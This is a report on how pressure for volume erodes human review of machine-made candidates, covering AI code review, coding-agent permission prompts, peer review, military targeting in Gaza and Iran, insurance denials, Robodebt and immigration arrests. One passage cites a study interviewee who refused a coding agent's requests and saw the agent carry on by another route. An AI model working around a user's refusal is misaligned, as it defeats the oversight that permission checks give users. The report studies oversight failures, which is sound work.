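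| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and to have approved the additional changes quickly. That fits both the backlog explanation and the earlier finding that people in a hurry favour whichever verdict takes less work. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and reviewers may sensibly have saved their comments for the riskiest changes.

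Other results fit habituation poorly. The share of changes that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, so the company as a whole wasn't accepting a larger fraction. Reviewers also don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. After the target, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

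The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these measures miss many defects. But bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones from AI-written code.

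If the threshold fell here, much of the fall came from company policy. The company let AI reviewers cover most changes and, towards the end, approved some automatically. An individual reviewer can keep the same standard while the organisation routes a third of the changes around them. The flat rate of reversals could mean that the automated reviewers made up for the missing people, or that faults had not yet been noticed. He and colleagues didn't link later faults to the person who approved each change, so this study can't distinguish between habituation, trust and backlog either.

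### People who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or editing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may cover different users and requests, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

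A 97% approval rate isn't alarming in itself. Nearly all of the commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they don't say yes to everything. (Someone may reject a plan just because they have thought of a better one.)

To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so the command text usually contained enough information to recognise the danger. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

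We can't tell whether this decline was loosening, because Anthropic didn't report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of safe commands at the start, like ordinary users, the early d' would be 0.93. If they still refused 3% after 50 requests, d' would have dropped to 0.24, meaning they could barely tell safe commands from dangerous ones. If they refused only 0.5% by then, d' would still be 0.93, and the entire decline would be loosening, with c going from −1.4 to −2.1.

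The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own files, because the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would produce a decline between groups even if no individual became less careful. Anthropic was also comparing people with a product it wanted customers to adopt. Still, the testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so the true rate could be much lower and still be high.

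*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, ranging from actual losses to demonstrated weaknesses. The way users reviewed agents' requests contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because a single session could produce hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves any code hidden inside it.

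Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests lead people to allow everything. We can't tell from the reports how common this is, because they cover only cases where something went wrong or could have. But the reasoning fits signal detection theory. If requests contain no clue to their danger, users can't distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones (d' is zero), and reading more carefully doesn't help. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the best policy is then to approve them all, unless approving a dangerous one is at least about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Better evidence about each request would help these users more than a stricter threshold.

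Refusing an agent's request may also achieve little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, describes one interviewee's account of refusing several requests and seeing the agent carry on by another route. The study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since people can also approve requests out of fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver.

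Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. That figure includes developers who did so for only one type, and some actions deserve little attention. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users are more likely both to hear of incidents and to tire of approval requests.

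Many people eventually stop deciding case by case. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's data began with permission checks switched off. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grew with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues point out that in similar usage records, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, a change that would look like a complete loss of standards if only approvals were counted.

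### Where nobody asks for more acceptances

Conference reviewers' workload has risen steeply, though they have no quota to fill. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them.

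The STOC committee responded by changing its submission rules for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start, and a human author must explain each one in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it with the authors' consent.

Even with the limit, STOC's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions, about twice the roughly 800 that each of the two previous conferences drew. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so the limit may still have prevented a larger increase. It restrains prolific authors but doesn't address growth in the number of people who submit one or two papers each.

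The video could have more effect on the decisions. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. That makes rejection quicker than acceptance for a reviewer with too many papers, the reverse of the patent examiner's position. The video rule should tighten the threshold, but good results may be lost when people explain them badly. We don't know yet whether the threshold has tightened, because authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027.

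A conference can also have an unannounced output target. Suppose 30% of submissions are good, the committee usually accepts 30%, and its reviewers have a d' of 1.5. About a third of the accepted papers are then bad. If submissions triple and only 15% are good, a committee that still accepts 30% has to lower its cut-off from 1.07 to 0.78, and 62% of the papers it accepts are bad. A committee that accepts a fixed number of papers would have to raise its cut-off.

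Peer review was already letting through some visible faults. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. This doesn't show that reviewers had loosened their standards, since many may never have checked references, and a paper with invented references can still contain a sound result. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. When AI writes the whole review, the human reviewer's threshold is absent from the decision rather than lowered.

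Others have restricted entry more directly. In 2025 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. The maintainers of curl ended cash rewards for security reports and later stopped accepting reports for a month. DataFusion's maintainers let their queue grow. None of these gatekeepers published data that would show whether their thresholds changed, but they could limit submissions or let them wait, which a reviewer with a quota cannot do.

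These restrictions differ in which candidates they keep out. In the earlier poor pool, a cap that removes half of the candidates at random gives the careful reviewer twice as long for each one but leaves the false share at 61%. A rule that discourages mainly bad candidates lowers the false share even if the reviewer doesn't change, as the automated filter did in that example. Ending cash rewards and asking authors to explain their own work are attempts to discourage bad candidates. A limit of five papers is closer to the random cap, because an author with six good papers has to leave one out.

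## What happened when armies, agencies and insurers demanded more machine-flagged cases?

Open-source projects and conferences can limit submissions when they run out of reviewers. An army at war, or an agency that has already counted the savings in its budget, may instead demand more approvals and use machines to supply the candidates. Evidence about such cases comes mostly from leaks, journalism and court files. None of these sources measures d' or c, but some describe how people changed their standards.

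### Gaza: "Bring us more targets"

The Israeli military began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, after Palestinian armed groups attacked Israel. One of its tools was Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to those groups. The ratings reportedly ran from 1 to 100. Here, a candidate is a person the machine has flagged as a militant, and accepting a candidate means approving that person as a target.

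Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It opens by describing a book that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published under a pen name in 2021. The commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and proposed a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war.

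The officers described strong pressure to keep up the number of strikes. In passages quoted by Truthout, one said that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets, and that they got through the existing ones very quickly. Nobody reported a fixed quota like those in police departments, but the demand was for more strikes, so this was an output target and not just a heavy workload.

Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person. One officer handled dozens a day and felt that a human added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", according to remarks to The Guardian quoted in Space War. According to +972 Magazine, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

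This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a male civilian from a male militant. For most of the decisions that mattered, the reviewer's d' was therefore close to zero, and a stricter threshold wouldn't have made the approvals more accurate.

The reported accuracy of 90% came from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. If that rate applied to the whole list, which reached 37,000 people at its longest, about 3,700 people would have been flagged by mistake. The rate may not hold for the whole list, because the list grew and shrank as the people running the system changed what counted as a militant. The military also didn't strike everyone on the list, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people were struck by mistake.

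As in the earlier examples, the names that a lower cut-off adds are wrong more often than those already on the list. Suppose a list of 20,000 people is 90% correct, and a lower cut-off extends it to 37,000 people, of whom 85% are correct. The number of mistakes rises from 2,000 to 5,550, so 3,550 of the 17,000 added people, or 21%, are listed by mistake. An accuracy check on the shorter list would not reveal this.

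### Lowered by order, or lowered by drift?

Several of the reported changes were decisions by superiors. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) recounts that the newspapers' sources said Unit 8200 widened the search settings in the first weeks of the war. Officers also said they had been told to treat Lavender's output as an order and not check it independently. If so, a reviewer who approved a name after 20 seconds was following the new standard, and that person's own judgement need not have changed.

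In other accounts, the loosening of thresholds sounds more like drift. One officer said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system without being asked, because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer said this made sense at the time but was, in retrospect, a serious decision that senior commanders hadn't made.

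The second account is the clearest description of loosening in any of these cases, though it is one person's recollection. The officer had seen the count fall and made up the difference, much as troopers in Washington did after missing a monthly target. The first account is harder to classify because the officer didn't say who chose the lower threshold.

A principal can correct reviewers who have drifted by comparing their decisions with the written standard. But if the principal has changed the standard itself, this comparison won't show a problem, because the reviewers' decisions will match the new standard.

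### Israel's answer and the outside analysts

The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A spokesman said choosing targets was a separate process in which an intelligence officer and a field commander both had to approve each target. Two Israeli academics quoted by Elliott say that senior intelligence officers and lawyers examine the machine's suggestions in a "target room" and sometimes send them back.

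Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both sides may be right. The military may be describing how the process was designed, while the officers may be describing how people used it under pressure. The military hasn't explicitly denied the 20-second figure.

The published numbers suggest haste. Israel said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were available for this work at any time. If every target had gone to one of them, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is far more than 20 seconds, but not long to decide whether an attack is lawful. Analysts had probably examined some of these targets before the war.

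A former military lawyer replied to Elliott that lawyers don't have to review every target and often can't in large-scale combat. The lawyer also objected to relying on unnamed sources, who may be biased or know only part of the process. That objection is reasonable, because the officers who spoke to journalists may have been the most troubled ones, and outsiders can't compare them with colleagues who said nothing.

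*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can verify the claims without access to the systems. But it considers the number of strikes too large for people to have analysed each target thoroughly. It attributes the reported haste to automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers, and fatigue. In signal detection terms, fatigue would mainly reduce d' and pressure would mainly lower the threshold, while automation bias would lower the threshold for flagged people in particular. All three would produce more wrong approvals, and the interviews don't show how much each contributed.

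Reviewers may also have received little feedback. RUSI cites the claim in +972's report that the military stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If so, reviewers would rarely have learned that they had approved the wrong person, and the military's only error rate would have been the one from its early sample.

### Iran: 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that before the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest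 but doesn't create targets directly.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets had been hit after 24 hours and 13,000 after about a month. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, give the 13,000 figure for the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The often-repeated rate of 1,000 a day therefore describes only the opening of the war, when the military was working through a list it had prepared in advance.

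No public document sets a number of targets that reviewers had to approve. The pressure seems to have come from the pace of the campaign and from leaders who treated the number of targets as a sign of success. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military used these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that its leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the admiral in charge, Brad Cooper, had reportedly warned Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Officers in Gaza described attacking at a lower threshold when they were running out of targets.

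Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Under normal procedure, legal advisers review each target and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. How long this took per target in Iran is not public. Three people familiar with the procedure told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

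### What do we know about the school in Minab?

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since about 2015.

Many people immediately suspected AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. No inquiry has publicly answered them, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026.

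The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official inquiry to have published its conclusions. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's September findings. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the report.

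In March, the press reported a preliminary finding from the Pentagon's own investigation, which held the US responsible and suggested that outdated targeting data was the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The investigators had also examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but their answer isn't public.

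The rest of the account comes from unnamed sources. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. They thought analysts had missed public information about the school and small changes in satellite images, and that AI might have caught the mistake. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed because the military's computer systems weren't connected.

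Failures like these are losses of skill. The people who decided couldn't tell this target from a good one because existing information didn't reach them. A stricter threshold would have helped only if they had known that information was missing.

However, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. They approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

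If this is true, commanders knowingly lowered the threshold for evidence because of volume pressure, and the change was not a gradual drift among tired analysts. But the school would then be a poor example of a machine-made candidate, since people seem to have put the site on the list long before Maven existed. Maven may have contributed speed, because commanders could act on far more of the old list in a day than anyone could recheck.

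Mistakes also increase with volume when standards stay the same. If one target in 200 is wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 in a day makes five such mistakes. So we can't infer a lower threshold from one terrible mistake on the first day.

Civilian deaths don't give us the error rate either. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, of nearly 1,700 civilians killed in Iran in the first 40 days. The count doesn't separate people killed in attacks on real military targets, where the question is whether the expected harm was proportionate, from any killed because the target was wrong.

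The US military has also done less than usual to find out. Analysts normally do a detailed third stage of damage assessment after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said this hadn't begun by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Before the war, the Pentagon had cut its centre for protecting civilians from about 40 staff to nine, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whoever made the decision.

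### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

In civilian life a wrong decision is easier to trace, because the person affected can complain. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A Cigna program called PxDx checked the tests and treatments on each claim against a list of those the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, the program flagged it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denial.

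Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds and that the doctors didn't open the patients' files.

The candidate here is the proposed denial, so a doctor who signs it is accepting the candidate, even though the patient is refused. A doctor who signs whole batches unread is like the earlier reviewer who accepts whatever the machine flags, so the false share equals the share of the program's proposed denials that are mistaken.

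Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That is true, but patients could still receive a bill they had expected the insurer to pay.

A better defence of the 1.2 seconds is that a doctor can't add much by studying a claim that really does have the wrong code for a covered procedure, and the clinic can correct the code and resubmit. This defence depends on how often the program is right, so Cigna would need to check a random sample of its denials against full medical records.

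Appeals are a poor measure of how many denials were wrong. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If patients had appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won half of those appeals, the company would have recorded 7,500 mistakes, an apparent error rate of 2.5%. The appeals would not have shown how many of the other 285,000 denials were wrong.

ProPublica didn't report a quota of denials for PxDx, although the savings gave Cigna a reason to want more of them. A 2024 investigation described pressure on doctors who reviewed cases individually. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said that the company ranked doctors by productivity and that the way to keep up was to deny. Nurses had already drafted the denials, so signing one was faster than investigating the case. Cigna replied that it expected thorough, independent reviews and didn't allow doctors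 to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. If Day is right, accepting was easier for these doctors, as it was for the patent examiners. But this is the account of one former employee who was in dispute with the company.

### Robodebt: no reviewer left

Australia went further and removed most of the reviewers. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported when they claimed benefits with the income in their tax records. Where the two differed, officers investigated and often asked employers for payslips. They managed about 20,000 cases a year. The government wanted to recover far more, and its 2015 budget counted on savings of well over A$1 billion. Under the automated scheme that became known as Robodebt, the agency began sending as many as 20,000 letters a week.

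Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the scheme averaged the year's income over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The system averages the annual total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates a debt for the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though the person owes nothing.

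People who received a letter had to prove the system wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they didn't reply, the system generally used the average. Officers had previously needed evidence of what a person earned in particular fortnights, but under Robodebt a mismatch and a missing reply were enough to raise a debt.

This drastically reduced the evidence required for a debt. The government wrote the lower standard into the procedure, and staff, who no longer made most of the decisions, had not loosened their own thresholds. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law.

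We know more about this scheme's errors than about those in any of the other cases because it was challenged in court. In November 2019, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

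Even these figures don't quite give the share of cases that were false, because they count debts without a lawful basis, and some of the people with those debts had probably been overpaid. To find out how many, the agency would have had to collect the payslips, which the scheme was designed to avoid.

### 3,000 immigration arrests a day

In May 2025, the news site Axios reported that Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had told the leaders of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to aim for 3,000 arrests a day. Miller confirmed the goal on television and called it a minimum. When judges asked about the goal that summer, government lawyers said nobody had directed ICE or its field offices to meet a numerical quota. Both statements could be true if the goal was national and nobody divided it among the offices, but officers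 could still have felt pressure to meet it. Arrests stayed well below 3,000 a day through 2025.

Software supplies some of the leads. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir, the maker of Maven, a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. A high score means that officers will probably find the person at home, but it isn't evidence that the person is in the country unlawfully.

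There are no public figures on how long officers spend on each lead or how many they reject, but outsiders can follow the share of people with a criminal conviction. According to ICE data obtained by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the crackdown, about 35% of people booked into detention between October 2024 and mid-June 2025 had a conviction. The share was about 27% among those booked in during the first weeks of the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

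The government says it concentrates on the "worst of the worst" and about 70% of the people ICE arrests have been convicted of or charged with a crime. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cato, because many people have a pending charge but no conviction. The government also says that some people without a US record are wanted for crimes abroad.

The share of arrested people who have convictions measures yield, as the share of police stops that find a weapon does, only if the goal is to arrest people with convictions. The administration had said in January 2025 that it would no longer limit arrests mainly to people with criminal records, and someone without a conviction can still be in the country unlawfully. Arresting a person without a record is therefore correct by the administration's standard as long as the person is deportable, though it may be a waste of an officer's day if the aim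 is public safety. The definition of a good candidate changed, and the falling share of convictions can't show whether the evidence for each arrest also became weaker.

The mix of arrests changed too. ICE traditionally took many people from jails, where most have been charged or convicted, but in 2025 it made far more arrests on streets, at workplaces and in immigration courts. Suppose 60% of people taken from jails have a conviction, compared with 30% of those arrested elsewhere. If ICE goes from 300 jail arrests and 100 others a day to 400 and 700, the overall share with a conviction falls from 53% to 41%, even though the share within each group stays the same.

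Arresting people at their own court hearings looks similar to the Washington troopers' turn to easier offences. Officers know who will be there and when, and the government already has a file on each person. The evidence may be stronger than in a typical street arrest, but the arrest target still influences whom officers choose.

In July 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles found that agents were probably stopping people on the street without reasonable suspicion. The judge barred them from relying only on a person's apparent ethnicity, language, location or type of work. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September while the case continued. A stop on those grounds alone requires very little evidence about the individual, so if the judge was right, thresholds in these operations were low. The court record doesn't show whether the goal of 3,000 arrests had lowered them, because it has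 no comparison with the same agents under less pressure.

Detained citizens are the clearest false positives, since ICE can't lawfully deport them under any policy. ProPublica counted more than 50 Americans whom immigration agents held in 2025 after questioning their citizenship. The government keeps no public tally, so the true number is probably higher. We don't know how many people the agents stopped and released, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from this count or tell whether the rate rose with the number of arrests.

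### How much can cases like these prove?

These cases became public because something went wrong. An insurer whose doctors approved machine-made denials quickly and correctly wouldn't have attracted an investigation, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often volume pressure leads to bad decisions. We also can't attribute the errors to the pressure, because the cases don't show how the same reviewers handled similar candidates when nobody was asking for more.

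Each institution could have measured its own error rate with a fairly small audit.

| Case | Who lowered the standard, if anyone did | Check that would give an error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaza | Reportedly commanders, and some officers on their own | Later evidence about a random sample of flagged people, struck or not |
| Iran | Reportedly senior commanders | Fresh vetting of a random sample of listed targets |
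| Cigna | The company's procedure allowed batch approval | Full medical review of a random sample of flagged claims |
| Robodebt | The government, in the design of the scheme | Payslips for a random sample of mismatches |
| Immigration arrests | The government widened whom to arrest; the evidence required is unclear | Legal status of everyone stopped, including those released |

As in code review, the sample has to include candidates that reviewers rejected.

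Despite these gaps, the cases show changes that the experiments couldn't, because in a laboratory only the participant can lower the threshold. In most of these cases, the largest reported change came when someone above the reviewer widened the search, bypassed a warning or took the reviewer out of the process. The officer who added 1,200 names is the main exception. The cases don't show that drift among individual reviewers is rare, because an order leaves documents and witnesses, while a reviewer who gradually asks for less evidence may not notice the change and has no record of it to leak.

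## What keeps a threshold in place under volume pressure?

In the poor pool, where only 100 of the 1,000 candidates are good, no reviewer can meet a target of 250 without accepting bad ones, so the principal has to change the target. Reviewers' thresholds may drift even without a target, so the principal also needs a way to notice.

### Counting something other than acceptances

Bans on police quotas seem to have changed little in the US, partly because departments kept judging officers by their numbers under another name. A principal could instead reward good results. However, a reviewer can raise the yield, the obvious measure of results, by accepting only the easiest cases. The table shows this for the poor pool and a reviewer with a d' of 1.5. The score adds a point for each good acceptance and subtracts a point for each bad one.

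| Cut-off | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Yield | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.86 (target of 250) | 74 | 176 | 30% | −102 |
| 1.25 (careful reviewer) | 60 | 95 | 39% | −35 |
| 2.21 (fewest total errors) | 24 | 12 | 66% | 12 |
| 2.90 (easiest cases only) | 8 | 2 | 83% | 6 |

A reviewer paid for yield would choose the last row, or an even stricter cut-off, and miss at least 92 of the 100 good candidates. A reviewer paid by the score would choose the cut-off with the fewest errors. If accepting a bad candidate does three times as much harm as missing a good one, the penalty should be three points. The principal can calculate the score without checking any rejected candidates, because the reviewer already forgoes a point for every good candidate they miss.

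Reviewers who choose their own cases can still inflate their scores, for example by approving many spelling corrections. Assigning cases at random prevents this. Someone other than the reviewer also has to judge the results, or the reviewer can falsify them. The main drawback is delay, since it can take years to find out that a patent is invalid or a drug is unsafe.

Rewards can make people less likely to miss rare targets, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but people often respond weakly to them. In the experiment with squares of dots, participants moved their thresholds only about a third of the way to the best position.

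Reviewers also respond to what their employer seems to want. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), guidance on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for EU institutions, describes a study of AI-assisted hiring and lending that included experiments with 1,400 professionals. Employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. A new score may therefore have little effect if managers keep asking why the queue isn't moving.

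### Making a yes as much work as a no

When rejecting a candidate takes more effort than approving one, the difference can act like a quota. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to clear a queue of 100 candidates, and approving one takes a minute while rejecting one takes 20. The reviewer has time for at most 26 rejections and must approve at least 74 candidates, even if only ten are good.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. The experiment didn't test whether people would accept fewer wrong labels if accepting one took more effort. The best evidence for that is the New York memo. After it, officers had to hand in written explanations for their stops, and they found a weapon in a larger share of weapon stops.

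Written reasons take time. If approving also took 20 minutes, the reviewer in the example would get through only 30 candidates in ten hours. A principal could instead make rejection quicker, for example by letting reviewers return a candidate with a one-line reason and leaving the submitter to work out the rest. This would remove the pressure to approve without slowing the queue, but good candidates with minor flaws might never come back.

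Written reasons can turn into stock phrases, as they did on the forms New York police filled out after street stops, and a language model can now write a plausible reason in seconds. A form would be harder to fake if it asked for something the reviewer could learn only by checking, such as which test fails without the proposed code change.

The EDPS suggests that organisations might ask operators to explain why they reject a system's output. These explanations could help developers fix the system. But if operators don't also have to explain acceptances, the rule makes it easier to agree with the system than to reject its output.

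### Sending fewer candidates or allowing more time

A cap on the queue, like the submission limits at conferences, protects the time available for each case but doesn't improve the pool. A fixed review time also protects it. If each case gets 15 minutes and a reviewer has 20 hours a week, the reviewer handles 80 cases a week and the rest wait. The evidence from patents suggests that more time leads to better decisions, but it also means a longer queue or a larger payroll.

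Time pressure may also make bad advice more harmful. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong AI advice caused errors that people would have been unlikely to make alone, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't raise this rate, though the experiment may have had too few cases to detect an increase. It did bring people's answers closer to the wrong advice, which could make the resulting errors more serious.

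Filters leave more time for each remaining case and can improve the pool, but they discard some good candidates that no human sees. The filter in the earlier example removed 468 bad candidates and five good ones from the poor pool. If someone checked a random 100 of these 473 discards, they would expect to find about one good candidate, which is too few to tell whether the filter loses 5% of good candidates or 10%. Running 200 known good candidates through the filter would be more informative. At a 5% loss rate it should discard about ten, so 20 discards would be a clear warning that the rate is higher.

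When there are too many decisions for people to review them all, the EDPS suggests reviewing a representative sample, with more checks where the risk is high or the system is unsure. This keeps the workload manageable, but the review often comes after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample get no review.

### Planting items with known answers

Airport baggage screeners decide within seconds whether an X-ray image might show a prohibited item. Bombs and guns are so rare that screeners would almost never learn from real bags alone whether they can spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them frequent feedback and lets employers measure their performance.

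*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. The airports that adopted it may also differ from the others in other ways, and the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

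Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 people searched for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. In one part of the experiment, some participants also saw 50 planted images, each containing a T, mixed in with the others. After each planted image, a red circle marked the T. People found more of the Ts in the ordinary images when the planted ones were present, and false alarms stayed rare.

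The benefit depended on what the experimenters planted. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted image contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in planted images, which may explain the difference.

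In the fourth experiment, some participants received no feedback, but planted images still helped them find the letter that appeared in most of those images. Across both groups, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted images work mainly by making targets seem more common, though people who received feedback found more targets overall.

This limits how much planted items can help reviewers of machine-made candidates. If every change a software company plants is missing a security check, its reviewers may get better only at spotting missing checks. A varied set might help more widely, but Becker and colleagues used only simple letters and didn't test this.

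Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback. People found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as we would expect if their threshold had shifted. The students in the later experiments raised so few false alarms that Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate d' or c, so the two methods may have worked differently.

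Planted items can also loosen a threshold. If reviewers are looking for good candidates in a mostly bad pool, planted good ones could make them more lenient. When reviewers are looking for faults instead, planted faults should make them more alert and so stricter about accepting.

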